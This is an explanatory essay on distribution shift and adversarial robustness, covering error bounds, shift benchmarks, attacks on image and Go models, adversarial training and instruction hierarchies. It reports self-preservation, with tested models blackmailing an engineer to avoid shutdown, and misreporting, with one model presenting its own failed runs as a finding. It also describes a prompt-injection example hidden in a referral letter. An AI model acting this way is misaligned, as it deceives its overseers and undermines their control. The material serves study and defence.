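$D$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the set, between how often the two models disagree at the old hospital and how often they disagree at the new one. Ben-David and colleagues write it as half of the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence. $D$ is never larger than the fraction of probability that has moved, because it leaves out differences between films that could not affect the output of any model in the set. Developers can estimate it without labels.

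The joint error $J$ belongs to whichever single model does best across both places:

$$J=\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\,[\,R_P(h)+R_Q(h)\,]$$

If $J$ is large, no model in the set works well at both hospitals, so training at the old one is unlikely to produce a good model for the new one.

The proof uses the best joint model, $h^*$. On new films, $f$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most $D$ more often on new films than on old ones. On old films they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most $R_P(f)+R_P(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

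Ben-David and colleagues suggest estimating the distance by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If it mistakes a share $e_P$ of the old cases for new and a share $e_Q$ of the new cases for old, then $D$ is at least about $1-e_P-e_Q$, provided that $\mathcal{H}$ contains both the classifier and a model that always answers "no". Zech and colleagues' network for recognising hospitals made so few mistakes that, for networks of that kind, $D$ is at least 0.999. For a pneumonia model with a 5% error rate at Mount Sinai, the upper bound on the error rate at the NIH is then about 105% plus $J$, which rules out nothing. The actual pneumonia network did get worse when it moved between those hospitals, but it still did much better than guessing.

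The bound is loose even for shifts that are much harder to detect. If the classifier could identify the hospital only 60% of the time, $D$ would be at least 0.2, and the bound would allow a 5% error rate to rise to 25% before adding $J$.

Estimating $D$ from a finite number of films makes matters worse. For $m$ unlabelled films from each hospital, the full theorem adds an allowance for sampling error of

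$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails and $v$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the models are. For a simple linear model, $v$ is roughly the number of adjustable weights. With 1,000 weights, 100,000 films from each hospital and $\delta=0.05$, the allowance is 1.98, or nearly 200 percentage points. Getting it down to five points would take more than 250 million films from each hospital, and modern networks have far more than 1,000 weights.

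*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating $J$ usually requires some labelled cases from the new place, which the bound was meant to do without. $J$ can also be large even when the inputs look the same. In the example of the swapped cats and dogs, $D$ is zero, but every model's two error rates add up to 1, so $J$ is 1.

Later researchers have tightened the distance $D$. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that $D$ is loose partly because it takes the worst case over both models in the pair, although the developer already knows which model the hospital will use. Fixing that model as $f$ and searching only over $h'$ gives a smaller distance. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) applies a similar idea to trained networks, searching for a simple "critic" that agrees with the model on old data and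 disagrees with it as much as possible on new data. If the strongest critic found disagrees with the model on 1% of old films and 12% of new ones, the model's error rate should rise by no more than about 11 points, plus an allowance for sampling.

This works only if the true labels disagree with the model no more than the worst critic does. The paper justifies that assumption on the premise that a simple function of the network's existing features could be highly accurate under the shift. Like retraining only the last layer, this depends on the network having already learned the right features.

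The alternative is to measure the error rate directly. If a radiologist labels 400 randomly chosen films from the new hospital and the model gets 10% of them wrong, its true error rate there is very probably between 7% and 13%.

### Building a test of shift

Before a model reaches a new hospital, developers often want to measure how far its accuracy will fall there. They can simulate the move by keeping all the data from one hospital, region or period out of training and testing the model on it. Shuffling all the films together before splitting them would defeat the purpose, because films from every hospital would then appear in both the training and test data.

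WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts taken from real applications, contains a version of each. In Camelyon17-WILDS, the task is to decide whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the test patches come from a hospital that supplied no training data. In iWildCam-WILDS, the task is to name the animal in a photograph from an automatic camera, and the test photographs come from cameras in new places, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds. FMoW-WILDS consists of satellite images, with training images from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018. A model's score on this dataset is its accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst.

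Testers should report accuracy in the worst region separately because an average can hide it. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in regions that supply 95% of cases, but only 50% of the time in the region that supplies the rest. Its average accuracy is still 88%. But the lowest of several scores is also partly bad luck. If a model is truly 90% accurate in each of five regions and is tested on 100 cases from each, its lowest score will typically be 86% or 87%. Testers should therefore also report the number of cases from each region, and preferably confirm a bad result on new cases.

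A large number of images can be misleading too. Patches from one slide share a stain and a scanner, so a model tends to get many of them right or wrong together. If the correlation between its errors within a slide is only 0.1 and each slide supplies 100 patches, then by a standard formula for clustered samples, 10,000 patches provide about as much information as 900 independent ones. One held-out hospital is also only one example of a new hospital, however many patches it supplies.

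It also helps to have people read the same new cases without the model. The model's score could fall because the new cases are harder, in which case unaided people should also do worse on them. If only the model does worse, its score probably fell because of the change in conditions, not because the cases are harder. The increase in the model's error is also needed to calculate the passed-on share.

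### When old scores predict new ones

Recht and colleagues tested an unusually mild shift in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They built new test sets for two standard image collections, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Existing models still did significantly worse on the new images.

The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new images. The models kept almost exactly the same order, and each extra percentage point on the old test corresponded to more than one extra point on the new one. These results count against the suspicion that years of competition on the same test images had produced models suited to those images and little else. In that case, the newest models should have lost the most, since their developers had had the most chances to adapt to the old test.

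In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in many other shifts, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on old data, after converting both with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, which expresses an accuracy as a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 97.7% about 2. For many shifts the points lay close to a straight line. $R^2$ measures how close, and equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a line.

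| Old data and new data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and its repeated test | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, later years and worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, models trained on wildlife only | 63 | 0.536 |

When accuracy on a variant of CIFAR-10 was plotted against accuracy on the original, simple older methods such as logistic regression lay on the same line as deep networks. Training for longer, or on more of the same data, moved a model along that line but not off it.

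Miller and colleagues offer a simplified model of how such a line could arise. Imagine two classes of input as two round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with spread $\sigma$. A linear model chooses a direction $\theta$ and classifies each point by which side it falls on. Its accuracy on old data satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P)=\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\,\|\theta\|}$$

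Now let the shift multiply the distance between the clouds by $a$, multiply their spread by $c$, and push their centres a distance $b$ in opposite directions along a random line $\Delta$. Then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q)=\frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P)+\frac{b}{c\,\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen without knowledge of it, so the last fraction is only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or 0.003 with 100,000 dimensions. Ignoring it leaves a straight line with slope $a/c$, which is the same for every linear model regardless of its accuracy.

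Miller and colleagues used a slope of 0.7 in a simulation. At that slope, a model that is 80% accurate on old data is 72% accurate on new data, one at 95% falls to 87.5%, and one at 99% falls to about 95%. The gap between the last two models grows from four points on old data to more than seven on new data. Recht and colleagues found a similar widening with real photographs.

The theoretical bounds do not capture this regularity. They make accuracy on new data predictable only when they guarantee that it is nearly equal to accuracy on old data, but the measured accuracies were often predictable even though they were quite different. The line helps in choosing between models, because the model with the best ordinary test score will probably also be the best after the shift. Finding out how accurate that model will be requires labelled cases from the new conditions.

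The clearest exception was a change of hospital, so hospitals have particular reason to be careful. On the tissue patches of Camelyon17-WILDS, models that were 95% accurate at the old hospitals were anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accurate at the new one. Neither averaging each kind of model over ten training runs nor training first on ImageNet removed this spread, but strongly altering the images during training narrowed it. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and imaged the tissue. The derivation above assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the direction the model uses, which would be false for a model that had learned to rely on stain colour.

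Some artificial shifts also broke the pattern. When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as real photographs. It is hard to tell from the images that only the second kind of noise preserves the relation, so it is safer to check with several models whether the line holds for each new kind of shift than to assume it does.

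### Whether very broad training removes the problem

If a model fails on conditions missing from its training data, one could try to include every condition. Miller and colleagues found some early evidence on this in networks trained on ImageNet before they learned the task at hand. These networks were more accurate on both old and new data. On the satellite images, they stayed on the same line relating old accuracy to new accuracy as networks without the extra training, so they lost as much accuracy as their old scores would predict. On the wildlife photographs, they followed a different line. The researchers guess that this is because ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps with a new camera position but is of little use when every picture is taken from directly above.

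Further training could also remove the benefit of broader data. Networks trained only on ImageNet and then used on CIFAR-10 categories lost less accuracy on the repeated test than the usual line would predict. Networks that were trained further on CIFAR-10 lost as much as the line would predict.

The models of 2026 have had far broader training, and some of their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that learned systems only work close to their training examples. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The solutions to those open problems could not have been in its training data, because nobody had found them yet. GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games that come without instructions.

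A model's success on new problems is only weak evidence that it will succeed on familiar problems under new conditions, and vice versa. An open problem in mathematics is new, but it is written in the same notation as thousands of solved problems, and the standard for a proof is the same. Interpreting a chest X-ray from another hospital is a familiar task for the model, but the scanner, the patients or the labelling rules are different.

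Failed attempts also do less harm in mathematics than in hospitals. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of ten. With 50 independent attempts and a reliable way to check them, it has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one correct proof, and the failed attempts waste only computing time. A pneumonia model usually gets one attempt at each film, and a hospital that had a quick and reliable way to check the model's answer could use that check to diagnose pneumonia without the model.

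Medical examinations are another case of new questions under familiar conditions. In *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4 answered about 90% of questions in the style of the American licensing exam, well above the usual pass mark. Yet they list poor generalisation beyond the training distribution among the main obstacles to replacing doctors. Their review covers literature only up to September 2025, so it cannot show how the latest models perform.

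More recent sceptical evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tried to hand its own work to AI models. In the autumn of 2026 it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the criteria they would apply to a human employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these criteria on average. The work on each task would have been sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

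The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a major finding about the models.

A second round in November, which included newer models, had a similar result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results but were 17 points apart on the real tasks, so a buyer could not have told from the benchmark scores alone which was better at this work.

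These results suggest that broad training has not made models reliable at everything, but they don't measure distribution shift. Nobody tested the models on the same tasks under familiar conditions, so a poor score could be due to unfamiliar conditions or just to hard work. The selection of tasks also makes the models look somewhat worse. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates it. Work that meets 65% of the criteria can also be useful if an employee finds and fixes the rest.

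Comparing a model's scores on different benchmarks shows that its ability is uneven, but it also shows little about how any one score would change under different conditions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, far below its score on FrontierMath. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that the model set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in programming.

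To measure how far accuracy falls when conditions change, a tester has to keep the problem fixed and change its surroundings. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* did this with language models in 2026 and found that they were often brittle, especially on safety-related decisions. This suggests that broad training has greatly widened the range of problems models can solve, but that their answers still depend on the setting.

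### How trained behaviour carries over

Developers also train models to behave well, for instance to refuse dangerous requests or to accept being shut down. This training covers a limited range of situations too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a gap in it when it tested Claude 4 models in fictional dilemmas where they could act on their own. The models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to the earlier safety training. Nearly all of it had consisted of conversations, with no examples of a model using tools to carry out a task.

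In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the story called the AI Claude than when it used a randomly chosen name, a change that looks trivial to a person. The researchers think the model was partly treating the scenario as fiction and defaulting to what AIs do in stories.

Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation in dilemmas similar to those in the tests, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misbehaviour on tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%.

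They then trained the model on conversations much less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The assistant is not in danger and has no tools. This training worked as well as the largest set of imitation dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

The two kinds of training did equally well on the original test, but not in an automated audit covering many other situations. There, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misbehaviour, while training on imitation dilemmas had brought no such improvement. Anthropic saw something similar in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on imitation dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

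Training on cases that resemble a test can raise the score while leaving behaviour elsewhere much the same, so developers can no longer rely on the test to reveal problems. Kutasov and colleagues prefer to train on material unlike the test and treat a better test score as a sign that the training has carried over to new cases.

Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the advice worked. The quality of the answers clearly mattered, because misbehaviour rose to 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. In separate experiments, training on documents about those principles, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers suspect that models generalise better from reasons than from examples of correct behaviour alone. They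 worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

Their successes may also be unusual. Lindsey (2026), writing from the same company seven months later in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That makes it harder for a tester to tell from a good answer and its explanation whether the model would behave the same way elsewhere.

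## Testing a model against a deliberate attacker

The tests described so far measure a model's accuracy on cases that nobody has altered to fool it. An attacker, like the clinic that edits its X-rays, looks for the change to each case that is most likely to fool the model. The model's average accuracy is a very poor guide to how often the attacker will succeed.

### How small changes add up

A linear model shows why. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so each one is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a model takes each number, subtracts its average over all photographs, multiplies the difference by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. It answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below.

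An attacker may change each number by up to 8/255, which is the usual limit in this research and amounts to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. To make a dog look like a cat, the attacker raises every number with a positive weight and lowers every number with a negative one. The total rises by

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

If the attacker changed every number by the same amount but in random directions, most of the changes would cancel out. The typical shift would be

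$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.017$$

or about 55 times less.

Whether 0.96 is a large shift depends on the totals that ordinary photographs produce. Suppose that in photographs of cats each number's average is 0.01 away from its overall mean, in the direction of its weight's sign, that in photographs of dogs it is 0.01 away in the other direction, and that the numbers otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. Photographs of cats then score 0.31 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11, and the model is right about 99.7% of the time. Random noise of the maximum size barely affects this accuracy. The attacker's change is no larger at any pixel, but it shifts the total by three times the size of the average score, so the model is wrong on practically every photograph.

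Ordinary neural networks fail in much the same way, even though they are not linear and neighbouring pixels in real photographs do not vary independently. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences against such attacks, includes a network with ordinary training that classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10's test photographs correctly, but none of them after an attack within the 8/255 limit.

### Robust accuracy

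Robust accuracy is the share of cases that a model gets right whatever permitted change the attacker makes. For images with a limit of $\varepsilon$ on each value, it is

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\Big]$$

Nobody can try every possible $\delta$, so testers search for one that causes an error. The standard method calculates which way to move each pixel to raise the loss, moves them all a small step, pulls back any that have gone past the limit, and repeats. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. A failed search does not prove that no such $\delta$ exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*).

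RobustBench also records cases in which a stronger attack lowered the figure:

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy against AutoAttack | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% | 0% |
| Early adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Defence based on differential equations, 2021 | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Top of the ranking, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
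| Modified version of the top network, 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

The modification in the last row seemed to add 1.5 percentage points of robust accuracy, but the modified network did slightly worse than the original against an attack that took account of the modification. A new defence can make the standard search harder without making the network safer, so testers need to design an attack for each defence.

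Robust accuracy also depends on which changes the tester permits. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that real attackers can rotate an image, stick a patch on it or look for an unaltered image that fools the model. It also says there seem to be trade-offs between resisting different kinds of attack. A high score against changes of 8/255 is of little use to a hospital if its clinics can crop the films. A hospital that suspects its clinics of editing films would first have to find out what they can edit, whether they see the model's answers, and how many times they can try.

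### Linearity and fragile features

Researchers disagree about why networks are so easy to fool. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed essentially the same explanation as the arithmetic above in 2015. They argued that networks behave almost linearly over short distances, so tiny changes to thousands of inputs add up. If a network were exactly linear, a single step in the right direction would be the best attack. In practice, attacks that take many small steps and recalculate the direction each time work much better, and Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network's curvature matters too. Linearity also does not explain why training makes a network so sensitive in those particular directions.

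One answer, which Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019, is that images contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that do predict the category, and that networks learn to use these patterns because they improve accuracy. The pattern in the linear example is of this kind. It classifies 99.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, but an attacker can reverse it at will.

Their best evidence came from deliberately mislabelled data. They altered images so that a network would mistake them for another category, labelled each image with that wrong category, and trained a new network on them. A person looking at the training set would have seen, for example, dogs labelled as cats. Yet the new network learned to classify ordinary images correctly, so the alterations must have contained something that also occurs in real pictures of cats.

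If this explanation is right, networks trained on similar data should learn many of the same fragile patterns, and an attack on one should often work on another, which does happen. The explanation would also mean that fragile features are shortcuts only in that they fail when somebody tampers with them. Unlike the markers on X-rays, a faint pattern could work at every hospital, and tests at other hospitals would then never reveal that a model depends on it.

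### Features that share neurons

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) looked for the cause of adversarial examples inside the network. A feature here is anything the network represents, such as fur or wheels, and each corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron activity. Networks often represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. The directions then can't all be at right angles, so features interfere with each other.

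Let $v_j$ be the direction for feature $j$, of length 1, and $a_j$ how strongly that feature is present. When the network reads off feature $j$, it gets

$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum is the interference from all the other features. In an ordinary image few features are present at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can make it large by slightly activating many unrelated features. If 200 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, activating each of them by 0.1 adds a full unit of "cat" to an image with no cat in it.

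Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, makes the network easier to attack. They used small artificial networks that compressed 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstructed them. The networks represented more features when the features were rarer, so the researchers could control the amount of superposition by changing how often features occurred. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. When networks were trained to resist attacks, superposition fell.

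They could confirm only half of this in a real image classifier, ResNet18, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real network. They compared versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different sizes. Superposition is also hard to measure, so they trained a second network to rebuild ResNet18's activity from a limited number of features. This worked better for the more robust versions, which suggests those versions had less superposition.

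Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) went further in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* by predicting what an attack would look like. In their simplest network, a matrix $W_e$ compresses the input and a vector $w_c$ reads off the evidence for each category $c$. To push an input from category $j$ towards category $k$, the best small change is proportional to

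$$W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

A standard attack then searched for harmful changes without access to this formula. With six categories in two dimensions, the changes it found had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the predicted ones, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0. With 90 categories in 30 dimensions, the similarity was 0.92. When the network had as many dimensions as categories, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

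Their networks may also explain why attacks transfer. Networks with different random seeds arranged features differently if the features occurred independently in the training data, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. If the features occurred together in a strong pattern, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred. An attacker without access to a hospital's model may therefore be able to fool it with attacks developed on a substitute trained on similar films.

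The evidence from realistic networks is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10's ten categories, with a narrow layer just before the output. When that layer had two dimensions, interference between categories predicted an attack's side effects on other categories with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. But the network with two dimensions was only 58.7% accurate, too low for most uses, compared with 89.3% for the one with ten. In networks without a narrow layer, heavy use of a common training technique called weight decay raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that interference is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it.

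Elimadi (2026) tried to connect interference with the fragile patterns of Ilyas and colleagues. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* uses the same kind of artificial network as Gorton and Lewis, but with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Networks trained to resist attacks dropped exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer features to share the neurons. The link is plausible, but the set-up made this result very likely. No weak feature had a value above 0.2, while the attacks were about 1 or more in size, several times what was needed to wipe out any weak feature. Elimadi also chose a range of sparsity in which attack-resistant networks consistently dropped more features than ordinary ones.

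### How close every image is to every category

Salvatore and colleagues explain the same weakness geometrically. For each category $c$, they consider all images, including meaningless ones, to which a network gives a probability $p(c\mid x)$ above 0.9. If this set extends in almost every direction, almost any image will be close to it, so a small change will be enough to move the image into the set.

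To sample the set, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network was more than 90% confident. They then measured the number of dimensions with the participation ratio,

$$d_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along their $j$th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary along a single line and 3,072 if they vary equally in all directions. For an ordinary network it was about 3,060. For real photographs of a single category it was about 10. A different method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The paper's headline contrast between 3,060 dimensions and 20 takes one number from each method, but the gap is huge either way.

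For a simplified case they worked out how distance depends on dimension. Replace the set of confident images by an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions and typical radius $R$, placed at random in a space of $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\Big(\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R\Big\}\Big)^2$$

The 6 appears because the squared difference between two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. With $D=3072$, this term is about 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. Salvatore and colleagues put the total squared distance at about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions and about 50 for those that extend in every direction.

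The usual attack changes each of 3,072 values by 8/255, which covers a squared distance of only about 3, far short of even 50. The formula therefore explains why more dimensions bring the categories closer together, but not why attacks of the usual size succeed.

Salvatore and colleagues provided better evidence by measuring 18 real CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. In networks with higher robust accuracy, the sets of images classified with high confidence had fewer dimensions, although nobody had trained the networks for this. The squared distance from random noise to the set ranged from about 600 for the sets with the fewest dimensions to nearly zero for those with the most, and distances from real photographs followed the same pattern. Even the most robust networks' sets had participation ratios of about 250. Most samples from the sets looked like noise to a person, but a few from the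 most robust networks looked like horses, dogs or deer.

This is only a correlation, and part of it may come from the 90% cut-off. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident about photographs they classify correctly, but robust ones are typically 60% to 70% confident. The cut-off is therefore stricter for robust networks, and that alone could make their sets smaller.

Most of these explanations are compatible. Near-linear behaviour lets small changes add up, fragile patterns and interference both give the attacker something to change, and a set of confident images with thousands of dimensions could be the result. The main disagreement is whether the fragility comes from the data or from the network. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to patterns in the data, which would mean that a robust model has to give up useful information. Stevinson and colleagues reply that the same feature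 can be robust or fragile depending on how the network stores it, so a network with enough room could perhaps keep the feature and still resist attack. Salvatore and colleagues think fragile patterns alone can't explain why robust networks shrink the whole set of images they accept, as well as ignoring some features. No experiment has settled the question for a network of realistic size.

### Training on attacked inputs

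The main defence does not depend on knowing the cause. In adversarial training, developers attack the model during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. In place of the average loss on ordinary examples, they minimise

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} l\big(x+\delta,\,y,\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. At each training step, the computer first searches for a harmful change to every image and then adjusts the model to do better on the altered images.

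That search takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation. They also introduced the network at the top of RobustBench. They trained it on 300 million artificial images, using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, and it reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% on tiny photographs in ten categories.

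More computing power would improve robust accuracy slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many smaller training runs, varying the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. The curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, and they estimate that reaching it with existing methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many as they used. They attribute the ceiling to the test itself, because about a tenth of the altered images no longer fit their original labels, so an answer that counts as wrong may be reasonable. The next section covers how far altered images sway people.

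Faster methods train the network against a much cruder attack. During training, the network sometimes suddenly loses its resistance to stronger attacks, with no warning sign in the training loss. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that avoided this collapse in only about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, it avoided collapse in all four runs and reached a robust accuracy of 50.45% on a small network. Developers who use such methods need to test with a stronger attack than the one they used in training.

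Adversarial training usually also makes a model worse on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended networks with undefended ones, matching the designs as closely as possible for all but two. The average loss of accuracy on unaltered images ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the kind of attack. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, it was 7.6 points. The average losses were much larger, up to 29.5 points, when measured against the best undefended network of any design, but that comparison also includes differences unrelated to the defence.

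Whether a defense is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an undefended network gets every attacked image wrong, and all mistakes are equally serious. The average defended network in Bunzel's comparison for CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 53.4% and loses 7.6 points on ordinary images, so it makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than about 12% of images. The best network in RobustBench's ranking is only 1.1 points less accurate on ordinary images than the undefended one listed there, which lowers the threshold to about 1.5%. A hospital with no reason to expect tampering might reasonably decide against even the best defended network, unless attacks would cause much more serious mistakes than the usual ones.

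### A winning strategy against superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a demanding test of whether these weaknesses disappear once a system is good enough, because Go programs learn by playing against strong opponents and also search through many possible continuations before each move. KataGo is one of the best and plays far above human level.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version of KataGo. Attacks on image recognition rely on tiny changes to the input, but this attacker played ordinary legal moves. It leads KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, and KataGo misjudges the danger to the ring until the attacker captures it.

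The attack could succeed even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far more than it needs to play at a superhuman level. It also worked against other Go programs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned to carry out the strategy without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs. Nobody could have predicted this weakness from the programs' excellent records against normal opponents.

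KataGo's developers responded with a form of adversarial training. In December 2022, they set 0.08% of the program's practice games to start from positions in which the ring strategy was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more variations.

Tseng and colleagues (2024) then attacked the improved versions in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* A new attacking program beat the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023 in 91% of games, using a different trick that made KataGo repeatedly give away two stones. KataGo examined only 512 positions per move in those games, and the trick worked less well against deeper search. Another attacker returned to the ring strategy and won 56% of games against a network from May 2024 that examined 65,536 positions per move. A human expert could copy these attacks too.

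This was a fairly light version of adversarial training, because so few practice games were devoted to the known attack, and a heavier version might have worked. Still, the result shows that a defence based on known examples can leave closely related attacks open. The developers had added many positions with the ring strategy, and a new variation of it still beat their system.

### Hostile text

Language models are harder still to test, because an attacker can write anything and there is no natural limit like 8/255. A user may try to persuade a model to break its safety rules. Somebody may also hide instructions in a web page or document that the model will later read, which is called prompt injection. For example, if a hospital used a language model to summarise referral letters, a clinic could add a sentence to a letter telling the model to mark the case as urgent.

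Model developers try to prevent this by ranking instructions according to their source. OpenAI ranks its own system instructions first, then the application developer's, then the user's, and last any text the model gets from tools such as a search engine. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it is compatible with the higher ones. A sentence in a referral letter would count as tool output, so it could not override the hospital's instructions.

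In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, to keep to this ranking. They trained it on thousands of attempts to make it break simple rules, such as never revealing a PIN. The rules were simple so that a short program could check whether the model had obeyed. A second language model wrote each attack, tested it and revised it several times before the defending model trained on the final version. This is adversarial training again, with a language model searching for attacks.

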